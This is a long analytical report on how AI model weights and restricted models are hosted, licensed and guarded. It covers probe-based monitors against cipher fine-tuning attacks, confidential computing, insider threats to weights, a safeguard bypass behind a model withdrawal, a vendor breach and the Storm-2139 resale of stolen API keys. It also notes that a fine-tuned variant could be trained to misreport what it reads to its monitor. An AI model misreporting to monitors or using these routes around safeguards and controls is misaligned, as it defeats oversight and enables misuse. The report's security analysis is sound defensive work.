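### Watching the variant answer

Once the fine-tuned variant is in use, the provider can screen each request and answer. An ordinary text classifier has the same trouble with coded text here as with the training file. But the variant itself has to interpret the code, and the provider can read the numbers it computes while doing so.

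*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes a monitor that uses a model's internal activations to detect harmful prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, many times, for harmless purposes such as answering questions about proteins and for harmful ones using seven codes. They then trained a probe to estimate how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations at the prompt's last token. A provider could block every prompt that scores above a threshold and send less certain cases to a human reviewer.

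The researchers trained the probe on four of the codes and held out the other three, one of which belonged to a different family. For comparison, they gave the same task to OpenAI's moderation classifier, a Claude model from October 2024, and the fine-tuned variants themselves. They told the Claude model and the variants to look out for codes.

| Monitor | Detected in its best code | Detected in its worst code |
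|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | 0.2% | 0% |
| Separate Claude model | 100% | 45.8% |
| The variant judging itself | 99.9% | 87.4% |
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% |

Claude did badly on the two codes that disguise a message as ordinary text. The variants did better because they had learned the codes, but relying on them is risky, since an attacker who trains a variant can also train it to misreport what it reads. The study claims over 99 per cent accuracy for the probe, but this is true for only six of the seven codes. The exception was a code the probe had not been trained on.

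False alarms matter just as much to honest customers. The researchers describe the probe's false-alarm rate as low to moderate, and it depends on where the provider sets the threshold. On variants trained for harmless purposes, the probe judged at least 99.6 per cent of prompts correctly, but that figure seems to combine harmless prompts with openly harmful ones, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms. If a variant receives 100,000 requests a day, 10 of them harmful, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will flag about 1,000 harmless requests along with the 10 harmful ones.

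The probe takes little compute to run, and the provider does not need to know which code an attacker uses. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new codes, but adding a single family of codes to its training data improved it dramatically. Nobody has shown how well the probe works against an attacker who knows about it, and the researchers did not test it on attacks that use harmless phrasing. They also found signs of harmfulness in at least 100 independent directions in the activations, so one probe may miss harmful content that another would detect.

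### Nova Forge and earlier stages of training

All of these defences assume that the customer starts from a finished model. In December 2025, Amazon launched Nova Forge, which lets customers start from checkpoints, copies of Nova models saved partway through training. From that point on, customers can mix their own data with Amazon's, and the resulting model runs on Amazon's cloud. A drug company, for example, could train a model on its research records alongside general text, which should make the model less likely to forget old skills than training on the records only at the end.

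This gives the customer more influence over what the model knows, whereas ordinary fine-tuning mostly affects how it behaves. If a developer kept dangerous material out of the early training data, a customer could add some, and a classifier would have to find it in a much larger body of text.

Refusal training also comes late, so an early checkpoint has had little or none. Someone has to add it after the model has been trained on the customer's data, and the model's safety depends on how well they do it. SafeGrad would need adapting because it keeps a model close to a starting point that is already safe. The probe might also work less well on early checkpoints, since its designers tested it only on variants of one finished model.

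Because Amazon runs the model, it can still choose its Forge customers, test what they build, screen the model's answers and cut off access.

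## How closed models run on cloud companies' machines

Many companies buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than from Anthropic, often because they already keep their data and pay their computing bills there. A machine needs a model's weights in readable form to run the model. If a cloud company operates that machine, the developer has to trust the company with the weights, unless the hardware can stop the company from reading them.

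### From the developer to a Bedrock server

AWS divides its cloud into regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. According to AWS's *Data protection*, every region that offers Bedrock has one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer whose models AWS sells. The Bedrock team owns and operates this account, which is a walled-off set of storage and machines. After the developer delivers its model, AWS copies the developer's software for running and training the model into the account. The developer then has no access to the account, so it cannot read the logs or customers' prompts, or watch what AWS does with the model.

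Stored weights should be encrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes a common arrangement in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the first. The second key never leaves a separate key management service. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage because a thief would also need access to the key service to decrypt it.

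When a server starts up, it fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key and decrypts them in memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers too immature for models with hundreds of billions of weights.

Bedrock's newer servers use an inference engine (the software that feeds prompts to a model and collects its answers) named Mantle. AWS's December 2025 post *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes its main features. Mantle's machines have no remote-login tools, so AWS employees cannot sign in to them. Automated systems administer the machines, and software updates need a valid signature before they can go live. The services that handle weights also produce signed measurements of the software they are running, which would reveal an unauthorised change.

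A customer's prompt is encrypted on its way to Mantle, where the model processes it and generates an answer. AWS promises zero operator access for this exchange, with exceptions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes the promise subject to terms for particular models, and its *Data retention* explains that some developers will offer a model only if AWS staff review content.

AWS operates every step after delivery. Its promise about operators is mainly to customers about their data, but it also helps the developer, because an engineer who cannot sign in to a server will find it harder to copy the weights. But AWS also writes the software, signs the updates and could change the design. Outsiders have trouble checking promises of this kind. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite one outside review, in which the security firm NCC Group examined AWS's claims about Nitro, the system underneath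 its servers. The review took place in 2023, before AWS announced Mantle.

### Services the developer runs itself

AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS. Unlike with Bedrock, Anthropic runs the model, while AWS checks the customer's identity and permissions and sends the bill. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* warns that customers' data may not stay within AWS, because requests may go to Anthropic's "primary cloud".

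| | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the model servers | AWS | Anthropic |
| Who processes prompts and answers | AWS | Anthropic |
| Who sets usage limits | AWS | Anthropic |
| When new features arrive | On AWS's schedule | Usually the same day as on Anthropic's own API |

Anthropic recommends Bedrock to customers who need certain US government security approvals or who want AWS to be the only company processing their data. The other service benefits Anthropic by letting it watch for misuse and change the safeguards itself.

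Anthropic's weights may be within a cloud company's reach even when Anthropic operates the servers. A developer can rent bare machines from a cloud company and run its own service on them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat as one of the two basic forms of hosting. The cloud company then has no role in answering prompts, but it is still a custodian of the weights because it owns the hardware.

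Google and Microsoft sell comparable services. Google's Vertex AI is the closest counterpart to Bedrock. Microsoft began offering Claude through its Foundry platform in November 2025. At that point, Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure while Microsoft handled access and billing, an arrangement more like Claude Platform on AWS. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, by contrast, covers far more than hosting.

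### How confidential computing works

In conventional hosting, the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory. *Security Model*, by the AI developer Cohere, says the company's encrypted hosting service addresses this problem. Confidential computing tries to solve it with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The hardware enforces the separation, because anyone who controlled the operating system could switch off a barrier made only of software. The hardware also disables debugging tools, which would otherwise let an administrator pause the program and inspect it.

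An enclave is of little use to a developer who cannot tell whether one is really running. The host could start an ordinary program, call it an enclave and ask for the key. Remote attestation is the procedure that prevents this, and in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design it works as follows:

1. The developer and the host settle on a program that will load and run the model. They compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
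2. The host starts the program in an enclave on its server. As the machine boots, security hardware takes hashes of the start-up software, the operating system and the program.
3. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the public key and the hashes into an attestation document and signs it.
4. The enclave sends the document to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
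5. If they match, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host relays this message but cannot read it, since only the enclave has the private key.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and begins to answer prompts.

AWS sells its customers the components to do this. In a talk summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS engineers Alex Graf and Sudhir packaged a language-model application and set a rule in AWS's key service to release the key only to software with the right measurements. A customer can also protect its prompts by checking the enclave's attestation document and then encrypting each prompt so that only that enclave can decrypt it.

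The steps above describe the main processor, but most of a large model's arithmetic happens on accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, which need protection too. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, have their own enclave and can take in encrypted weights and decrypt them only in their private memory. With older designs, the enclave on the main processor treats the accelerator as an attachment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted. Large models also run on many accelerators at once, and the paper does not cover the security of the links between them.

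Anyone who obtained the key that signs the attestation document could forge a document for any program and obtain the model's weights. AWS designs and operates the Nitro hardware that does the signing, so a developer who relies on it is still trusting AWS. Google's and Microsoft's confidential machines use processors from Intel and AMD, so the developer also relies on a chip maker with no stake in the hosting business. The host still installs the chips and has physical access to them.

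### What it takes not to trust the host

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's network and storage, and that each party treats the others as possible attackers. Anthropic says that securing its weights is one of its two main reasons for wanting such a system. A developer would need several things that ordinary hosting does not provide.

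Control of the decryption keys is probably the most important. The cloud company's own key service is convenient because it can already check enclaves. But the cloud company has network and physical access to that service, and could bypass its rules to decrypt the weights. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account on AWS might not need to attack the enclave. They could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the rule that says who may use the key, and decrypt the weights.

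The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine. This removes the host's control over the rules, but the developer has to build the service securely and connect to it over an outside network. Or the developer can put the key service inside an enclave, so that the key never exists anywhere else. This is even harder, because some enclaves have no permanent storage for keeping a key. For a particularly dangerous model, the developer could keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

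The program inside the enclave handles the weights in readable form and could send them out, so the developer has to inspect its source code and confirm that the running program was built from that code. If the host compiles the program alone, it could add hidden code. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which both companies compile the same code separately and check that the results are identical. The developer also has to withdraw key access from old enclaves. Otherwise an attacker can start a retired version with a known flaw, which will pass attestation because it was once genuine.

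The paper sets out a demanding design, but does not describe how Anthropic's hosts worked in 2025. It lists weaknesses that a careful developer could not remove, such as flaws in the chips and tampering before the hardware reaches the data centre. A thief might also copy the encrypted weights and wait for a way to break the encryption.

How strongly a developer should protect its model's weights depends on whom it wants to keep out. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out five security levels. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should withstand the usual operations of leading state-backed groups, and the fifth the best efforts of the most capable states.

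According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND's report strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for the top two levels. The enclave must resist physical attack, its code must be audited and signed, and the key must be created and kept inside it. The last requirement effectively rules out the cloud company's ordinary key service. At the fifth level, RAND also recommends a team of experts to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a developer of models this dangerous may also want to keep the weights from its own staff from the start of training.

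Anthropic's public commitments in 2025 were more modest, at roughly RAND's third level. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties security measures to how dangerous a model could be, Anthropic promised to protect its most capable models against most criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against states that target the company specifically.

### The dispute over cloud insiders

In October 2025, critics argued online that because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations, if Anthropic's policy covered corporate spies, it should also cover a senior executive at a cloud host who wanted a copy of Claude. Such an executive could go to a server, or send someone, and extract the weights from the hardware. The main critic's complaint was that Anthropic had promised something it was not doing, not that its defences were unreasonably weak.

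Defenders of Anthropic replied that many businesses rely on hosts they could not keep out by technical means alone, and that they manage the risk with other controls. Cloud companies restrict who can enter a data centre, log what staff do and sign contracts that penalise theft. They also run classified systems for the US government, so they presumably have experience stopping insiders. One defender asked which attack would get past these controls, and the critic replied that an executive with unlimited access to the hardware would have many options. The critic also thought that Claude mostly ran in ordinary data centres, not classified ones.

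The critic had a good case about the technology, since academic researchers with physical access to servers have extracted protected secrets from Intel's and AMD's confidential hardware. Both companies replied that they do not design these products to withstand such physical attacks. That is a fair description of the products, but it leaves out the host, which is the attacker a developer most needs to consider when it owns the building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list physical access among the hardware's risks.

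The likelihood of the theft is harder to judge. Executives rarely have the skill to do it themselves, and any technician who helps might report it. Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and earns money from selling Claude, so it would be risking a great deal for a model it can already run. These facts make a theft less likely, but they do not settle whether Anthropic kept its promise. A commitment to protect weights against a type of attacker normally means that the attacker would fail, whereas the defenders mostly argued that this one would not try or would be caught. One of them conceded that the cloud companies employ former government hackers who would see a well-designed network as an ordinary obstacle. The critic offered to bet at two to one that an independent expert would find Anthropic vulnerable.

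In an earlier post on securing frontier models, Anthropic had itself recommended a control relevant to this problem, multi-party authorisation, under which nobody has standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access must ask a colleague and give a reason, and then gets it only for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this to apply to hosting as well as training. The control works best against an employee acting alone, and less well if the person asking is several ranks above the colleague.

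Mantle, which AWS described two months after the dispute, addresses part of the critics' scenario. It has no remote-login tools, so an insider cannot copy the weights from a running server remotely. It offers less protection against someone with physical access to the machine, or against AWS deciding to approve different software.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A developer that cannot prevent a cloud company from accessing its model may still be able to make the company stop running it. In June 2026, the US government unintentionally tested how well this works when several companies host the same model.

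Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and AWS (2026) offered it through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic also gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The Commerce Department imposed the order, an export control, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

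Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. About four hours after the order arrived, AWS told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), by the outage tracker Pingoru, dates the notice to 01:26 UTC on June 13 (9:26 pm on June 12 in Washington). The last request may have gone through somewhat earlier or later than the notice.

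AWS acted at Anthropic's request, which Anthropic made because of a government order. The order stemmed partly from the work of Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By this account, the bypass was real but gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

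The government lifted the controls on June 30, after about 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The same protections had to reach Bedrock, where AWS runs the model. AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the company's testers had helped improve the protections. A developer with several hosts can still repair its safeguards everywhere, but only with the hosts' cooperation.

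Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious bypasses. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft criteria are how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If the government had accepted such a scale, the response in June might have been narrower. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

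*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and concludes that developers and their customers should now consider whether they need to check users' nationality. On Bedrock, AWS would be better placed than Anthropic to check, because AWS has the customer's account.

The episode was an easy test of recalling a model, because the hosts had every reason to comply and Anthropic and AWS only had to stop answering requests. Neither company announced that AWS had deleted its copy of the weights. A host that refused to cooperate, or a thief with a copy, could have kept running the model throughout.

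Service on Bedrock returned quickly. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese firm that resells Claude, reports a successful request at 3:50 pm Japan time on July 1. The model worked through Bedrock's older interface, but requests through Mantle failed in all five regions the firm tried. Customers may have been using Fable 5 without the protections AWS advertises for Mantle, though the failed requests do not show which software runs behind the older interface. AWS listed the model as active in five regions that day, up from two on June 10. If each listing means a copy in that region's deployment account, AWS had more copies of Fable 5 after the recall than before it.

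## Licences, early access and contractors

A cloud company that hosts a model mainly sells the model's answers. Other partners have deals for things ordinary customers cannot buy, such as the right to build on a model or early use of one that the developer considers too dangerous to release. Contractors who help develop models may also have access that no customer contract would allow.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

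In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said its agreement with OpenAI gave it the right to use OpenAI's models and infrastructure in products such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The companies revised the agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

The October terms contain the clearest public language about weights. They gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and to its research for a shorter period. Windows Report's *Microsoft’s IP Rights No Longer Covers OpenAI’s Consumer Hardware* defines research as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Models that OpenAI built only for research or internal use also counted as research. For other models, OpenAI excluded the architecture, weights, and code for running and fine-tuning from the research category. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these, so it could run and retrain a model without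 OpenAI's help.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) by itself, which the companies define as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Unlike a typical host, Microsoft could use OpenAI's intellectual property for this, although the resulting models would be subject to thresholds on computing power until someone declared AGI (Microsoft, 2025).

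Under terms dated April 27, 2026, Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI can sell through any cloud company, though its products normally launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, describes the non-exclusive licence as applying "after 2032", which conflicts with Microsoft's wording and is probably a mistake.

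The companies also scrapped the "AGI clause", which, according to the report, could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. The clause had been less of a threat since October, when Microsoft secured rights to models built after AGI, but an AGI declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its rights to OpenAI's research.

There is good evidence that Microsoft has copies of OpenAI's weights, though its licence to them does not prove it. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service, and in a court complaint about stolen access to that service, Microsoft (2025) calls the machines involved its own computers. Those machines need the weights to answer prompts. OpenAI also said in April that it was winding down the transfer of frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. This implies that material had been moving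 between the companies.

It is less clear which of OpenAI's models Microsoft has. Microsoft may never have received some of the models that OpenAI uses only internally, and after the wind-down it is less likely to receive new ones. Microsoft's summary of the April terms omits October's wording on weights and does not cover what happens to existing copies when the licence ends.

### Where the models behind Siri run

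Apple's arrangement with Google is harder to classify. On January 12, 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement (Google, 2026). The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, which power features such as Siri, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The new Apple models would run on Apple's devices and in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for requests that need a server.

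"Based on" could mean that Apple fine-tuned a copy of Gemini, in which case it would have had weights very close to Gemini's own. It could also mean that Apple used distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's abilities but has different weights. WinBuzzer's *How Apple Uses Google Gemini Models With Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that Apple distilled its on-device Siri models from the Gemini-based ones.

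Most of the commercial details come from the press. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites Bloomberg for the price of $1 billion a year and the model's size of 1.2 trillion parameters (weights). It cites the Financial Times for the claim that Apple signed a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. Apple declined to disclose the terms.

Early reports also suggested that Apple would host the main model on its own machines. Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini* (2026) mentions rumours from November 2025 that a custom version of Gemini would run on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, seemed to confirm this in January when he said, as 9to5Mac reported, that Apple would continue to use its devices and Private Cloud Compute. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then described Google as Apple's "preferred cloud provider" in remarks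 quoted by 9to5Mac, which suggested that the model would run on Google's machines.

Both descriptions were partly right. In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, so a request sent to Private Cloud Compute may now go to either company's data centres. The Next Web describes three tiers: Apple's own models answer simple requests on the device, Apple's servers handle moderately complex ones, and the largest model, with 1.2 trillion parameters, runs on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud.

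If that is correct, the most capable model behind Siri runs on Google's machines, and the deal did not give its weights to another company. Apple has the weights of the smaller models on its own servers, and every phone that runs a distilled model has a copy of that model's weights. But neither company has said that Apple received the weights of Gemini itself.

Others can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation even when its developer keeps the weights in-house. Apple did this for its phones with Google's agreement, but others try it without permission. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports complaints from Anthropic about illicit distillation, in which outsiders train their own models on Claude's answers.

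### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available because it was worried about large-scale cyberattacks (Nolan, 2026). The model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Finding a vulnerability helps defenders fix it but also helps attackers exploit it, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first.

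Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could scan their own systems and open-source software, and they agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

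Glasswing partners used the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so the programme itself did not give them the weights. Those three cloud companies were partners that also sold access to the model. If any of them had the weights, it was because they hosted the model, not because they were partners.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, for a total of about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from over 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement did not name them, but SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos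 access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* names several, citing the Financial Times, including Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange and NATO.

These criteria select the organisations that would suffer most from an attack, which may not be the ones least likely to lose control of an account. The security requirements are supposed to cover that risk, but Anthropic has said little about what they contain. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, told SC Media that adding partners would make access harder to control and increase the damage if the controls failed. Anthropic in effect replied that waiting was also dangerous. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need these capabilities to defend themselves.

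In the same post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. Yet a week later it released Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, to the public. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the safeguards were strong enough but not precise enough. Anthropic had said they needed to be both, and Fable's classifiers are strong partly because they block a lot of legitimate work, still including most biology research. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing than the previous version.

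### From a list of partners to an application form

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams weaker safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet. Those models are less capable than Mythos at security work. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Mythos.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who qualifies for each type of access. Defense Access is open to security teams protecting their own systems and to individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within days. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the applicant is authorised to test. Only organisations can apply, and a review may take weeks. Specialized Access is for a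 small number of organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used.

Anthropic tested the arrangement with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage cyber operations. The model attempted each of 10 challenges five times under each level's safeguards.

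| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The 34 completed attempts amount to 68 per cent. Without any safeguards, the model's success rate was 67.6 per cent, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) treats as the figure for Specialized Access. On this test, then, the classifiers do not lower a Red Team customer's success rate. Anthropic still blocks that customer from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems, but for most offensive work it relies on choosing the right customers and monitoring what they do.

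For this reason, Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets the period at 30 days. Some customers who already had zero data retention can keep it until Anthropic introduces automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, these customers have both weaker safeguards and less monitoring. Weaker safeguards seem to call for more monitoring, although Anthropic has at least vetted these customers.

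The US government and Anthropic together review each applicant for Specialized Access, according to Help Net Security. In April, Anthropic chose its partners itself while discussing the model with officials. A foreign bank or power company that wants the fewest restrictions now has to satisfy both Anthropic and the US government.

Customers can also use Mythos without joining an access programme. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that companies on its Enterprise plan could run the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches. This is narrower than direct access because customers can use the model only for the product's tasks. Direct access has also become cheaper. Anthropic charges from $8 per million input tokens and from $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third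 of the price it set in April for Mythos Preview.

The programme has probably helped defenders a good deal, though the numbers come from its participants. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic believes the real total is at least five times higher, since only some partners answered its survey. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published how many of them have been fixed. Others with a similar model could still find and exploit any that remain unpatched.

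This vetting does not reduce the number of places that hold the weights. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are one model with different safeguards. Any host with Fable's weights therefore seems to have Mythos's too, and anyone who stole them would bypass the verification programme.

OpenAI similarly sells GPT-6 Astra widely but offers GPT-6 Cyber only to eligible customers. Anthropic's comparison of rival models lists GPT-6 Cyber's result under Astra, as the counterpart to Mythos. GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent, but the two companies' models attempted different tasks, so the scores do not show which model would be more dangerous if given to the wrong customer. Once they have relaxed the safeguards for an account, both companies depend on that account staying with the people they approved.

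### The Mythos vendor incident

Later in April, Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tom's Hardware's retelling, *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors misused access that came with the job, and others then used the model too. To avoid attracting Anthropic's attention, the group reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as making websites, and no cybersecurity work.

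Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of its third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it had not detected any breach beyond the vendor's environment or any compromise of its own systems. This was Anthropic's own early finding, made before its investigation was complete. Tom's Hardware reports that the breach may also have exposed other unreleased Anthropic models, a possibility Anthropic's statement did not address.

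Neither account suggests that the group obtained the model's weights. They sent prompts to a model on someone else's machines, and Anthropic could end their access by closing the route they used. Every request also left a trace on a system they did not control, which limited what they could do in secret.

But somebody has to look for that trace, and requests to build websites are among the least suspicious an AI company receives. A classifier that screens for malicious code would have had nothing to flag. To catch the group, Anthropic would have needed to notice that unauthorized people were using the account, perhaps from the location or timing of the requests rather than their content.

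Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners carefully, but the reported access came through a vendor. According to CBS News, a small number of vendors help Anthropic develop its models, so they may need access to a model before any customer does. A developer that counts only its approved customers will therefore miss some of the people who can use a restricted model, including vendors' staff and anyone they let in.

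### Storm-2139 and resold access

The Mythos group apparently did not share its access. A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 ran a business selling stolen access, and Microsoft sued its members in federal court in Virginia in December 2024.

The network targeted the Azure OpenAI Service, where a customer's software identifies itself with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. The server normally treats anyone who sends a valid key as the customer. The Record reports that members of the network collected keys and other credentials that customers had left publicly exposed. Microsoft says in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that they altered the services' capabilities and resold access, with instructions for producing prohibited content, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

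Neowin's *Microsoft cracks down on global cybercrime network, Storm-2139, exploiting generative AI* describes a network in which some members wrote the tools, others modified them and offered them at different levels of service and price, and end users generated the images. Most of these users would not have had to steal anything or know how to get around a safeguard.

Here, too, the defendants used models without possessing them. The complaint accuses them of breaking into the computers that run Microsoft's service, and the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* lists DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, as one of the systems they abused. Microsoft could cancel a stolen key, forcing the resellers to find another. But vetting customers does little to prevent this kind of abuse, because the real owners of the stolen accounts had already passed whatever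 checks Microsoft made when they signed up. A single key can also serve any number of paying users.

Microsoft sued the people behind the accounts. It alleged racketeering, interference with its contracts and trespass to chattels (interference with its property, here its computers), and asked for damages and an order to make them stop. The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website connected to the network. Some members of the network began blaming each other, and others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

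The seizure also gave Microsoft's investigators new leads. In February 2025, Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer suspects to the police in the United States and abroad. An American injunction can quickly take down a website, but it is much less likely to stop a developer in Iran from building another.

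## Models installed in government networks

When a government runs a copy of a model in its own network, no outside company can cut off access to it. Microsoft could cancel the keys that Storm-2139 resold because every request still went to Microsoft's machines. The best documented government installation is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons research center in New Mexico.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

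OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published on January 30, announced that the company would work with Microsoft to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The model would be o1 or another from OpenAI's o-series, whose models reason at length before answering. Researchers from Los Alamos and the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that it would move Venado to a classified network.

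It is unclear how much of the work Microsoft did. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would both deploy the model, but Los Alamos' August announcement that the model was running did not mention Microsoft.

The weights of OpenAI's o3 arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. The laboratory then moved its Venado supercomputer to the classified network for weapons work, which cut off some of the other projects. Vox dates the move to August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote on August 28 only that it had happened earlier that year. OpenAI apparently did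 not have to deliver anything new for the weapons work.

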